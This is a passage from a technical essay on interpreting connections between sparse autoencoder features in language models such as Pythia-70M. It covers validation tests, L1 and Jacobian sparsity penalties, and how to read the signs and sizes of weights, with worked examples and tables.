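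The result was rough because Riggs and colleagues had not normalised the losses as they did for MLP layers, and because most layer 4 features never activated, which made that layer unusable. Some attention features may also have looked linear only because they were rare, like the output feature that needs two inputs.

Later work on a larger model makes the finding harder to dismiss. Erdogan, Tonin and Cevher (2025), in *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization*, replaced attention layers of Mistral-7B with least-squares matrices that see only the current token, starting with the layers that were easiest to predict. They compared average accuracy on eight benchmarks with a method that simply removes attention layers:

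| Attention layers replaced or removed | Accuracy with matrices | Accuracy with layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 70.1% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 70.0% | 69.4% |
| 12 | 68.3% | 66.5% |
| 16 | 58.8% | 52.9% |

Replacing eight layers with the matrices lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, but removing eight layers lowers it by only 0.8 points. These benchmarks therefore barely depend on those layers, so the small loss is weak evidence that the matrices imitate attention well. The comparison is approximate because the two methods choose their layers differently. The matrices have a clearer advantage at 12 and 16 layers, where the loss of accuracy is also larger.

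A good linear fit does not prove that a layer works as a per-token linear map. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) found that replacing attention in GPT-2 with linear maps did less harm than replacing the feed-forward layers, even though only the feed-forward layers process each token separately.

A matrix can predict an attention layer's output features from the current token's features because these are correlated with the tokens before it. Suppose an output feature is 1 when the previous word is "New", and "York" follows "New" in 19 of its 20 appearances. On these tokens, a weight of 0.95 from the input feature for "York" explains 95% of the output feature. But if we change the text to "the Duke of York", the output feature drops to 0 while the matrix still predicts 0.95, because the weight reflects how often "New" comes before "York" rather than how the attention layer computes the feature.

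MLP layers have no access to other tokens, but features on the same token can still be correlated. If two input features are almost always active together, the linear map W can put the weight on either one, or split it between them, with nearly the same error. The real layer may respond to only one. If the two features never occur separately in ordinary text, no amount of it will show which one.

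Olah argues that this risk arose when researchers moved from describing activations to replacing computations. An SAE that reconstructs activations in interpretable terms may be inconvenient for studying a computation, but it still describes what the activations contain. W, like a transcoder, replaces a computation, so it can mislead even when its error is low.

### A sufficient test

A convincing test of a connection matrix W would start with held-out data. Each document should be entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other, and some test documents should come from a different kind of source. The test should also report results for the first tokens of each text separately. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens of every text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. Doing the same here would remove many of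 the tokens on which outlier features are active, which are also where W's errors are worst.

For each output feature, the test should report W's relative error on tokens where the feature is active and how much W predicts on tokens where the feature is inactive. Testing rare features takes a lot of text, since a feature active on one token in 100,000 appears only about 100 times in 10 million tokens. The test should also compare W with the fitted MLP, with both trained until they stop improving.

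Next, the model should run with W in the layer's place. Its loss means little without two reference points, the loss with the output SAE alone and the loss with the layer's output removed or replaced by its average. If L stands for the loss in each case, the share of the layer's contribution that W preserves, setting aside the output SAE's own error, is

(L_removed − L_W) / (L_removed − L_SAE)

In the invented example this is 0.08/0.16, or 50%. Running the real layer on the input SAE's reconstruction would then show how much of the shortfall comes from the input SAE and how much from the matrix. The results should include the most affected tokens as well as the average, because Balogh found that some tokens are affected much more than others.

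The last test is whether W predicts the effect of changing input features. To switch off feature j, one subtracts its activation times its direction from x and runs the real layer on the result. Starting from x rather than the SAE's reconstruction preserves what the SAE missed. If W is right, output feature i should fall by Wᵢⱼuⱼ. Also comparing the values before the output SAE's threshold would separate errors in W from jumps caused by the threshold.

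Changes to the input features should be as large as those in real text, such as turning a feature fully on or off. In their slope-prediction test, Farnik and colleagues showed only that a slope recomputed for each token predicts the effect of a moderate change. Some tests should change two features at once, to detect outputs that depend on the product of the two. Features that usually occur together are especially informative, because switching off only one shows which one the layer uses.

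A good replacement should not have to copy every small slope in the real layer's Jacobian. Olah expects superposition to add many of these, because neurons that help represent one feature also help represent others. Large effects should match in sign and size, while small ones matter only if they add up. None of these measures has an accepted cut-off, so a result should be judged against the fitted MLP and a transcoder given the same tests.

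No one appears to have published all of these measurements for a connection matrix between SAE features, even for Pythia-70M. Computing power is probably not the obstacle for such a small model, since Whipp designed the experiments on raw activations to run on a single graphics card with 6 GB of memory.

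## Trading reconstruction against sparsity

A connection matrix could pass all of these tests and still be useless as an explanation if each row had some 32,000 non-zero weights, far too many for a person to read. With ten per row, the matrix would have 320,000 non-zero weights, about 0.03% of the billion in a dense one.

Removing weights makes the fit worse on the training data, so researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up and which part of the system should become sparse.

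| Where the penalty falls | What training can change | What becomes short |
|---|---|---|
| Feature activations | One SAE | The list of active features on each token |
| Entries of W | W only | The list of inputs to each output feature, over all tokens |
| The Jacobian | Both SAEs | The list of large slopes on each token |

A penalty on activations can even make W denser. Suppose a narrow SAE has one feature for "former" and a wider SAE has two, one for sport and one for politics. Each occurrence of the word still activates only one of these features, but an output feature that responds to "former" needs two weights instead of one.

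### An L1 penalty on W

With the SAEs fixed, the loss for a sparse matrix is

mean of ‖v − Wu‖² + α Σ|Wᵢⱼ|

Riggs and colleagues tried six values of α in Pythia-70M: 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻³, 0.1, 10 and 100. They plotted reconstruction error against the L1 penalty and looked for the elbow, the point where making the weights smaller starts to raise the error much faster. For both W and the fitted MLP, the elbow was at 10⁻³. The error there was slightly higher than they wanted, so they settled on 8 × 10⁻⁴.

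The values on either side of 10⁻³ in this sweep were 100 times smaller and 100 times larger, so the best compromise could be far from 10⁻³ in either direction. An elbow's position also depends on the scale of the plot's axes.

They then refitted W with this α on the linear features alone. The error and the penalty are both sums over output features, so each row of W can be fitted separately, and dropping some rows should barely change the others. The main benefit is that readers no longer see short, tidy sums for features that W predicts badly.

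The same α also has different effects in different layers. If a layer's input features are c times larger and its output features d times larger, the correct weights change by a factor of d/c and the squared error by d². Keeping the same balance between reconstruction and sparsity then requires multiplying α by cd. In Pythia-70M, the input and output norms are about 7 and 4 in layer 1, but 16 and 54 in layer 5. If feature activations scale with these norms, the same α is about 31 times weaker in layer 5 than in layer 1.

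Riggs and colleagues were unsure how to handle this and asked readers for advice. In the meantime, they divided the error by a factor based on the squared output norm and left the penalty unchanged. On the same assumption, this overcorrects, making the penalty about six times too strong in layer 5 relative to layer 1.

### What the penalty does to one weight

The effect of L1 is easiest to work out when no two input features are ever active on the same token. The error then splits into a separate term for each weight. Let w* be the weight that would fit best without a penalty, and let m be the input feature's mean squared activation over all tokens, including those where it is zero. Apart from a constant, the loss for this weight is

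m(w − w*)² + α|w|

For a positive weight, setting the derivative to zero gives

2m(w − w*) + α = 0

w = w* − α/(2m)

If this comes out negative, the best weight is exactly zero. Negative weights move towards zero in the same way.

One of the sums that Riggs and colleagues published for layer 1 has weights of 0.26, 0.23 and 0.10. Suppose that 0.26 and 0.10 were the true weights and that α is 8 × 10⁻⁴:

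| m | Reduction, α/(2m) | Fitted weight if the true weight is 0.26 | Fitted weight if the true weight is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.256 | 0.096 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

If a feature has an activation of 3 whenever it is active, m = 0.01 means it is active on one token in 900, and m = 0.001 means one in 9,000. W can therefore include one connection and omit another that is equally strong in the layer, because the omitted connection's input feature is active less often.

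These numbers are only illustrative, because Riggs and colleagues do not say how they averaged the two terms. For example, if they averaged the error over 2,000 output features but summed the penalty over all weights, every reduction in the table would be 2,000 times larger and hardly any weights would remain.

As the L1 penalty α increases, rare inputs lose their weights first, even when those weights matter more for accuracy. L1 keeps a weight if m|w*| is greater than α/2, but the weight can reduce the error by up to m(w*)². Suppose a rare input has m = 0.001 and a true weight of 0.39, while a common one has m = 0.1 and a true weight of 0.005. L1 removes the rare input's weight before the common one's, although the rare input's weight would reduce the error about 60 times as much.

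Outlier features, by contrast, can remain in many rows where they explain very little, because an input feature with m = 100 keeps any weight above 0.000004.

Scale also determines which input feature L1 keeps when two always occur together. If one is always twice as large as the other, it needs only half the weight to make the same prediction, so L1 gives it all the weight and sets the other's weight to zero.

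### Keeping rare connections

One remedy is to divide each input feature by √m before fitting, so that every feature has the same mean square, and to convert the weights back afterwards. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this in CircuitLasso, a method that fits L1-penalised linear maps between the SAE features of different layers. After conversion, the penalty reduces each weight by α/(2√m) instead of α/(2m). If α is chosen so that a true weight of 0.26 still shrinks to 0.22 at m = 0.01, the same weight shrinks to about 0.13 at m = 0.001, where the original penalty removed it.

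A second remedy is to use L1 only to choose the connections, then refit the chosen weights without a penalty. The refit in Pythia-70M, however, kept the penalty. Refitting without it would restore the weight from 0.22 to 0.26, but cannot recover a weight that L1 has already removed.

One can also add a fixed penalty, β, for each non-zero weight, whatever its size. But when features overlap, finding the best set of weights requires comparing a huge number of combinations. It is more practical to keep a fixed number of connections per output feature, much as TopK keeps a fixed number of active features.

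| Penalty | Keeps a weight if | Size of the fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on the original features | m\|w*\| > α/2 | \|w*\| − α/(2m) |
| L1 on rescaled features | √m \|w*\| > α/2 | \|w*\| − α/(2√m) |
| L1, then an unpenalised refit | m\|w*\| > α/2 | \|w*\| |
| Fixed price per weight | m(w*)² > β | \|w*\| |

Rescaling and a fixed penalty both rank connections by how much error they remove, which is the better criterion. But they also penalize the weights of rare inputs less, so more chance matches can enter the matrix and held-out text becomes even more important.

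### A second sweep, in GPT-2 Small

Yin and colleagues ran one of the few detailed sweeps of an L1 penalty on SAE features. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence and fitted maps between the outputs of whole transformer blocks, so their results are more informative about the penalty than about MLP layers. Without a penalty, infinitely many matrices could fit the data equally well, because each layer has 32,768 features and there are only 8,551 training sentences.

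They tested different penalties on a map from the final layer's features to a single output for whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. This map is like one row of W.

| λ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 71.1% | – |
| 0.00001 | 95.7% | 72.8% | 9,258 |
| 0.00005 | 85.4% | 72.5% | 1,899 |
| Strongest tested | 70.4% | 69.1% | 0.5 |

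Yin and colleagues chose λ = 0.00001 because it gave the highest test accuracy. But about 70% of the sentences in this dataset are acceptable, so the best map is only a few points more accurate than labelling every sentence acceptable. The next larger λ is at least as good a choice. It lowers accuracy by 0.3 points, but it also reduces the sum of the weights by almost 80% and lowers the test loss from 0.668 to 0.557.

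With the chosen penalty, about 82% of the weights are below 0.01, but 14% are above 0.41, which is roughly 4,600 input features for one output. The penalty that gives the best predictions may therefore be too weak to make a row of weights readable.

CircuitLasso was also tested on the components of 16 small transformers whose true connections are known. It missed 57% of the 53 true connections and added about seven false ones. The best method based on interventions missed 50% and added about nine. The L1 penalty tends to leave out connections, as the derivation predicts, but the intervention method missed a similar share, which suggests that the penalty is not the only cause.

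### Penalising the Jacobian

Farnik and colleagues train the two SAEs together instead of fitting a matrix between finished ones. With y for the MLP layer's output, their loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|Jᵢⱼ|

Dividing by k² turns the sum into an average over the k² pairs of active features. Setting λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs.

The language model's weights stay fixed, so training can reduce the slopes only by changing the features' directions or which features are active on a token. Farnik and colleagues rescale each decoder direction to length 1 after every training step. Without this, the input SAE could halve every slope just by doubling its activations and halving the lengths of its decoder directions.

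They first trained the output SAE on what the MLP layer produced from the input SAE's reconstruction. This was unstable, because the output SAE's training data changed whenever the input SAE did. In the final version, both SAEs learn from the layer's real activations.

As λ increases, the slopes become sparser and the SAEs eventually get worse. Farnik and colleagues compared the number of slopes above 0.01 with how well the language model performed on reconstructed activations. The best compromise was near λ = 0.5 in layer 15 of Pythia-410M and near 1 in layer 3 of Pythia-70M. When λ exceeded 1, every quality measure declined in the Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M layers where they varied λ.

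Nearly all of the damage was in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that the formula for J contains the input SAE's decoder, whose directions have a fixed length, and the output SAE's encoder, whose rows can shrink. Shrinking those rows reduces the slopes but also distorts the output activations.

Counting slopes above 0.01 has a weakness, as the count would also fall if every slope simply became smaller. Farnik and colleagues checked for this with Lp norms, which add up the p-th powers of the absolute slopes and take the p-th root. The larger p is, the more the largest slopes dominate. An example with five slopes shows the difference:

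| Slopes | L1 | L2 | L4 | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 1 |
| All halved | 1.5 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1 |

Halving every slope halves every norm, but shrinking only the small slopes mainly lowers L1 and L2. In layer 4 of Pythia-70M, it was mostly the small slopes that shrank, leaving the slopes slightly smaller overall and much sparser.

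Judging by automated scores in Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, the features of Jacobian SAEs were also about as easy to describe as those of ordinary SAEs. This is modest evidence, because earlier work cited by Farnik and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs scored about as well on randomly initialised transformers as on trained ones.

On Pythia-70M, the Jacobian penalty adds about 9% to training time. A pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train on 100 million tokens. A single ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so two would take 66.

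As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on transformers with randomly re-initialised weights. In both Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, the slopes were sparser in the trained model than in the random one, and the penalty helped more. This suggests that the penalty finds structure the model learned, rather than structure any MLP layer would have. But the comparison again counts slopes above fixed thresholds, so differences in scale between the trained and random models could account for part of the gap.

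### When sparser connections are worse

Fillingham's toy transformer provides a closer look at the trade-off. Fillingham and colleagues trained Jacobian SAEs with 12 non-zero values of λ for each of its four layers. The best value was 0.0012 in the second layer and 0.0033 in the third. No value helped in the first or last layer, so a single λ for a whole model may be a poor choice. (These values look much smaller than 0.5 or 1, but their formula doesn't divide by k². With k = 32, λ = 1 in the formula of Farnik and colleagues amounts to about 0.001 per unit of slope.)

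In their pruning test, a lower score means less change in the model's predictions. They calculated the score in two ways, comparing the pruned model first with the original and then with the model that already had both SAEs in place. The second version largely leaves out the SAEs' own reconstruction errors. For the third layer, in units of 100,000:

| λ | Compared with the original model | Compared with the model with SAEs |
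|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.57 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 0.0033 | 1.42 | 0.71 |
| 0.0047 | 2.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 4.03 | 0.10 |

Compared with no penalty, λ = 0.01 reduces the effect of removing connections on the model with SAEs to less than a tenth. But it also makes that model a poor copy of the original, and the total damage more than doubles. Choosing SAEs by the second column alone would therefore select the worst ones in the table.

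### Fixed features or features trained for sparsity

The choice between penalising W and penalising the Jacobian also affects what the features are trained to do. With fixed features, the SAEs are trained only to describe the activations, and W is limited to the features they provide. If one concept is spread over several features, a sparse W will miss some of them. This increases the error in predicting v, which researchers can measure.

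Training the features for sparsity avoids that problem, but a short list of connections is then weaker evidence about the layer. Suppose a layer computes

v₁ = 2u₁ + u₂

v₂ = u₁ + 2u₂

This takes four connections. If we replace the inputs with p = u₁ + u₂ and q = u₁ − u₂, and the outputs with r = v₁ + v₂ and t = v₁ − v₂, the same layer becomes r = 3p and t = q, which takes only two.

If u₁ is a feature for cats and u₂ a feature for dogs, the new inputs are "cats plus dogs" and "cats minus dogs". The connections are simpler, but the features are harder to understand. A token about cats also activates two inputs instead of one (setting aside that SAE activations cannot be negative). The reconstruction terms and the limit of k active features discourage such changes, while the penalty encourages them with a strength set by λ.

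A sparse Jacobian does not guarantee a sparse W. The penalty applies to each token separately, so an output feature could have one large slope on each token, but with respect to a different input each time. If this happened with 500 inputs across the tokens, every Jacobian would be sparse, but the corresponding row of W would still need 500 weights.

It would therefore be useful to fit W once between Jacobian SAEs and once between ordinary SAEs, and compare the errors at the same number of weights per row. No one appears to have published this comparison.

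### Sharing features or making the model sparse

Fillingham and colleagues also propose Staircase SAEs, which have no penalty on connections. The SAE at each layer reuses all the features of the earlier SAEs and adds a block of new ones. If a concept merely passes through a layer, the same feature can represent it on both sides, so it needs one connection instead of several. In the toy model, 55% to 75% of the active features at a given layer came from earlier blocks.

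Staircase SAEs' headline improvements over ordinary SAEs are 60% across feed-forward blocks and 63% across whole transformer blocks, but these use a score divided by the number of possible connections. Staircase SAEs have many more possible connections, up to 20 times as many in the last transformer block. In that block, their undivided score was 126% worse than that of ordinary SAEs, while their divided score was 89% better. Overall, without the division, staircase SAEs scored 19% better across feed-forward blocks and 29% worse across transformer blocks.

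On GPT-2 Small, the divided score improved by 39%. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind from that model, human judges had no clear preference, so sharing did not make individual features harder to interpret. All of these tests include the residual stream, which carries many features through unchanged. An MLP layer's own output is less likely to repeat its input, so sharing may help less there.

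Sparsity can also be imposed on the language model's own weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. For simple tasks, the smallest set of components that could still perform the task was about 16 times smaller than in dense models with comparable loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in the dense controls, which included Pythia-70M.

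A sparse model of this kind has readable connections without any separate matrix W, but it is a different model from the one a researcher may want to explain. The 2025 paper addresses this by training the sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. The bridges are trained so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well.

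## What the sign and size of a weight mean

Riggs and colleagues published two rows of their sparse matrix as examples, both from layer 1 of Pythia-70M:

v₃₀ = 0.26 "former" + 0.23 "old" + 0.10 "young"

v₅₀₅ = 0.68 "said" − 0.21 "said after a quotation"

They read the first as a weighted "or", because output feature 30 is active on any of the three words. They read the second as "A and not B", because output feature 505 is active on verbs like "said" when no quotation comes before them. Both readings fit the passages they looked at, but the weights alone aren't enough to establish that the layer computes the features this way.

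### The arithmetic of the two sums

In one passage, the "former" feature has an activation of 9.4, so it contributes 0.26 × 9.4, or about 2.4, to feature 30. At the same activation, the "young" feature would contribute 0.94.

If feature 505's two inputs, A and B, both have an activation of 5, their weighted sum is 3.4 − 1.05 = 2.35, so B removes less than a third of what A adds. The two terms cancel only when B's activation is about 3.2 times A's. This may well happen after a quotation, because A is strongest on tokens that mostly don't follow one and could be much weaker on those that do. When Riggs and colleagues removed the quotation marks from one passage, B's activation on "says" fell from 5.1 to zero. At 5.1, B subtracts 1.07, which is enough to cancel an A activation of 1.6 but not one of 5.

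A threshold would change both interpretations. Suppose feature 505 were ReLU(0.68A − 0.21B − 3). The result would be 0.4 with A alone at 5, and zero with both at 5. The same weights would then mean "A and not B" even when the activations are equal. If feature 30 had a threshold of 1, "young" at 9.4 would no longer activate it, and the sum would mean "former or old". The published matrix has no bias, but the output SAE has thresholds, and the weights have to compensate for them.

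### Which logical functions a sum can express

Let inputs A and B each be 0 (off) or 1 (on). A weighted sum of them without a constant is always 0 when both are off. The two weights can be chosen to match a function's values on any two of the other three combinations, but this fixes the sum's value on the third. So if one of those three combinations never occurs in text, a weighted sum can exactly reproduce any logical function that is false when both inputs are off.

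| Function | A alone | B alone | Both | Combination that must not occur | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 1 | 1 | both | 1, 1 |
| A and not B | 1 | 0 | 0 | B alone | 1, −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 1 | A alone | 1, 0 |

"Former", "old" and "young" are different words, so their features should rarely be active on the same token, which is why a sum works well as an "or". A sum works as "and not" only if B is a special case of A. Riggs and colleagues, for example, subtract yellow fruits from all fruits to get the non-yellow ones. If B also included yellow cars, the sum would give −1 for a yellow car instead of 0. The "and" in the last row is trivial, because if A never occurs without B, A alone means "A and B".

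With a threshold, ReLU(A + B − 1) computes "and", and ReLU(A − B) computes "and not" without any restriction on the text. However, even a sum with a threshold can't express every function. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, consider a feature that should be active when two numbers add up to 5. Before the threshold, its score is one term for the first number plus one for the second, so

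score(1, 4) + score(2, 3) = score(1, 3) + score(2, 4)

If both scores on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so the model needs intermediate features to add correctly.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) describe some features as close to boolean combinations of earlier ones. This finding needs similar care because it is based on statistical relationships between activations. It identifies the logical function that a feature resembles in ordinary text, but the computation that produces the feature may be different.

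### Comparing sizes

If an SAE's activations for one input feature were twice as large, the same layer would need a weight half as large. The contribution, weight times activation, would stay the same. Raw weights are therefore a poor basis for ranking the inputs to an output feature, as in this invented example:

| Input feature | Weight | Activation when active | Active on | Contribution when active | Average contribution over all tokens |
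|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.26 | 9 | 1 token in 1,000 | 2.34 | 0.002 |
| Q | 0.05 | 20 | 1 token in 50 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| R | 1.50 | 0.4 | 1 token in 100 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

R has the largest weight, P contributes most when it is active, and Q contributes most on average. To explain one token, a reader needs the contributions on that token. To summarise an output feature over a body of text, the average contribution is more useful, although it ranks rare but decisive inputs low.

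Whether a contribution is large also depends on the output feature's usual activation. A contribution of 2.4 is large if that activation is usually 3, and small if it is usually 50. So a weight of 0.26 in one row of W isn't necessarily a stronger connection than a weight of 0.10 in another.

### Negative weights without suppression

A least-squares fit can produce a weight of −0.21 even when B has no effect on feature 505, so the weight doesn't by itself show that the layer lowers feature 505 when B is active.

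Suppose that the residual stream already contains a direction, c, for "said" without a quotation before it, and that the layer reads only this direction, so v = 0.68c. Suppose also that A is an imprecise version of c that is weakly active after quotations:

| Token | c | A | B | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "said", no quotation before it | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.4 |
| "said" after a quotation | 0 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 0 |

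W takes A and B as inputs, but not c. The first row requires a weight of 0.68 for A. In the second row, A then contributes 1.09, so B must have a weight of −0.21 to bring the sum to zero. The fit reproduces both published weights, even though changing B would not change v.

Statisticians call B a suppressor variable because it improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another input. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe et al., 2014) describes the problem in brain recordings, where a channel that contains only noise can receive a large weight because it cancels the noise in another channel. The paper recommends converting the weights into a pattern. For a single output, the pattern is each input's covariance with the prediction, divided by the prediction's variance. If each kind of token in the table makes up 1% of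 the text and both inputs are zero elsewhere, the pattern is about 1.5 for A and −0.02 for B, which correctly suggests that B is irrelevant.

Yet a layer that actually subtracted 0.21B would produce the same values of A, B and v, so its pattern for B would also be −0.02, and the conversion would hide a real inhibitory connection. Distinguishing the two layers requires changing B and running the layer, because any statistic computed from these three activations would be the same for both.

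Curvature can also produce a negative weight. Two ReLU neurons can compute ReLU(u₁) − ReLU(u₁ − 2), which rises with u₁ until u₁ reaches 2 and then stays constant. Suppose u₁ is always 0, 1 or 3, and a second feature, u₂, is 1 exactly when u₁ is 3. Then u₁ − u₂ gives the correct outputs of 0, 1 and 2, but the weight of −1 on u₂ only corrects for the levelling off, because u₂ is not an input to the neurons.

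An input can receive a negative weight even if it tends to be active together with the output feature. Take two inputs with a correlation of ρ, and scale both to have the same variance as the output. If their correlations with the output are r₁ and r₂, the least-squares weight for the second input (in a fit with a constant) is

w₂ = (r₂ − ρr₁) / (1 − ρ²)

With r₁ = 0.8, r₂ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.7, w₂ is about −0.12. The negative sign means only that, for a given value of the first input, higher values of the second go with lower outputs.

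### Correlated inputs

An L1 penalty makes this kind of reading less stable. Suppose two input features and the output feature are all 1 on a thousand tokens. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) fit equally well and have the same L1 penalty. Now add one token where the first input is 0, the second is 1, and the output is again 1 for some unrelated reason. Only (0, 1) still fits perfectly, so a single token can determine which of the two features appears in a published sum.

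*Guidelines for LASSO and derivatives use under different dependence and scale structures* (2025) tested several ways of setting the L1 penalty on simulated data with 15 relevant inputs. When correlations were strong (a parameter of 0.9), the two more cautious methods selected fewer than 15 inputs, almost all of them relevant. A method that chose the penalty for the lowest prediction error was aimed at recovering all 15 but also selected irrelevant ones. A missing weight is therefore weak evidence that a connection is missing, especially if a similar input feature has a large weight.

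Sometimes the layer responds to what several features have in common. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports cases where feature splitting prevented SAEs from finding the direction that mattered for the computation. The weights of such features are easier to interpret together than individually.

### Checking a weight against the layer

Riggs and colleagues describe their weights as correlational and suggest using gradients or interventions to find causal connections, though their passages already include one kind of intervention. Removing the "former" feature lowers Pythia-70M's score for "Soviet" as the next word by 5.5 logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities). This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but the effect need not pass through output feature 30. Similarly, removing quotation marks from the text shows that B depends on the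 quotation, but not that B lowers feature 505.

Testing the connection itself requires changing the input feature in the residual stream and running the real MLP layer. If the weight of −0.21 is causal, switching off B where its value is 5.1 should raise feature 505's value before the threshold by 1.07. In the example with the direction c, switching off the input feature would have no effect.

A gradient check uses the layer's slope at the same token instead. It takes less compute, but slopes differ between tokens and describe only small changes. The Jacobian of Farnik and colleagues also sets the slopes of inactive output features to zero, so it misses inhibition on the tokens where B turns feature 505 off. Both checks therefore need to use the output feature's value before its threshold is applied.

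Farnik and colleagues also tried to interpret strong connections by reading passages. For each model, they listed the 32 pairs of features with the largest average absolute slopes and found the passages where those slopes were largest. They published five pairs from layer 15 of Pythia-410M:

| What both features respond to | Absolute slope | Input activation | Output activation |
|---|---|---|---|
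| Tokens before "'t", such as "didn" | 0.39–0.40 | 16.8–22.1 | 5.7–7.4 |
| "there", and verbs such as "may" after it | 0.33 | 0.5–7.6 | 4.5–5.0 |
| Parts of German names | 0.27–0.28 | 1.1–3.5 | 0.6–1.4 |
| "non-" | 0.25 | 14.7–18.4 | 3.6–4.4 |
| Food service | 0.23 | 1.0–5.8 | 0.9–3.4 |

The pairs were generally interpretable, but Farnik and colleagues consider it difficult to interpret them properly because the problem is subtle, and they left it to future work. In all five pairs, the input and output features respond to much the same text, so these connections seem to pass a concept through the layer rather than combine concepts. The pairs were selected from the strongest connections, and weaker ones may be harder to understand.

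The second row shows that a large slope can still produce a small contribution, because the contribution also depends on the input feature's activation. In one passage, that activation peaked at only 0.47. With a slope of 0.33, the input feature contributed about 0.16, while the output feature reached 4.6. Most of the output feature's activation must have come from elsewhere, although this pair has one of the largest average slopes in the layer.

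The slopes in these examples are absolute values, so they don't show whether the input raises or lowers the output. The summary statistics for all pairs are signed, and the median pair had a slightly negative average slope in each of the three Pythia models examined. This means at least half of the pairs were inhibitory on average, mostly very weakly. A negative sign is therefore too common to be evidence of a meaningful "not" on its own.

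Farnik and colleagues expected the input activation, the output activation and the slope to be correlated, but in a sample of 10,000 tokens from Pythia-70M, most of the correlations were only about 0.1. Weak correlations are consistent with a linear map, because a constant slope has no correlation with anything. They also mean that the connection is not necessarily strong in passages with strong activations, so Farnik and colleagues recorded all three values.

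### Large weights that never matter

Researchers can avoid spurious correlations by calculating weights from the model instead of fitting them to activations. Ameisen and colleagues do this for cross-layer transcoders, which they trained on an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The virtual weight from one feature to a later one is the same fixed dot product as for ordinary transcoders, but with the first feature's decoder vectors summed over the layers in between.

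The features share a space with far fewer dimensions than there are features, so even unrelated features overlap. In 1,024 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.03. But among 65,536 such vectors, each would have a dot product of magnitude greater than 0.125 with about four others. A weight that comes from this overlap is called an interference weight. It has no effect if the two features are never active in the same text. In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game had no clear connection to games.

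Ameisen and colleagues correct for this with co-activation statistics. If V is the virtual weight, a the activation of the earlier feature and b that of the later one, the corrected weight is

V × E[ab] / E[b]

where E is the average over many tokens. This is the average contribution of the earlier feature, with more emphasis on tokens where the later one is strong. Suppose the later feature always has an activation of 4 when it is active. An earlier feature with V = 0.2 is active on half of those tokens, at 3, so its corrected weight is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3. Another has V = 1.5 but never occurs with the later feature, and its corrected weight is zero.

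With this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But some connections with extremely small virtual weights also rose to the top because their features often occur together, so the ranking again partly reflects correlations in the text. The correction also handles inhibition badly, because an earlier feature that always turns the later one off is never active at the same time and so gets a corrected weight of zero.

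Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the effects of interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, which they expanded into 331 million virtual weights. They call a weight helpful if removing it raises the model's loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" makes the model more likely to predict "utions" next. In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only be harmful.

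Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to interpret, but for one that responds mainly to French word endings, some of the largest linked it to Arabic script. Ranking weights by their estimated effect on the predictions worked better than ranking them by size. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. This still leaves about 50 million weights to read, for a model much smaller than Pythia-70M.

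One feature in this model also had negative weights that act as a threshold that depends on the token, rather than meaning "not" or a correction. The feature is active on line breaks in repeated code declarations, and its strongest negative weights from tokens are for other kinds of white space. Attention to the surrounding code provides similar positive input for line breaks and other white space, and the negative weights raise the positive input that the other white space needs to activate the feature.

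In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), real and interference weights overlapped in size, so a simple size cut-off could not separate them. But when the researchers trained a toy model twice from different random starts, the real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. The researchers ask readers to treat the note as preliminary.

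Fitting a connection matrix to activations removes much of this interference. If an input feature is often active while the output feature is off, fitting tends to push the weight between them toward zero. Errors in fitted weights therefore tend to come from correlations between features in text, whereas errors in calculated weights tend to come from overlap between feature directions. For an MLP layer, E′W₂SW₁D gives a calculated weight for every pair of features, where S contains each neuron's average slope. If a calculated weight agrees with the corresponding fitted weight in W in sign and rough size, the connection is more credible than if only one of them were available.

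### Weights that arise by chance

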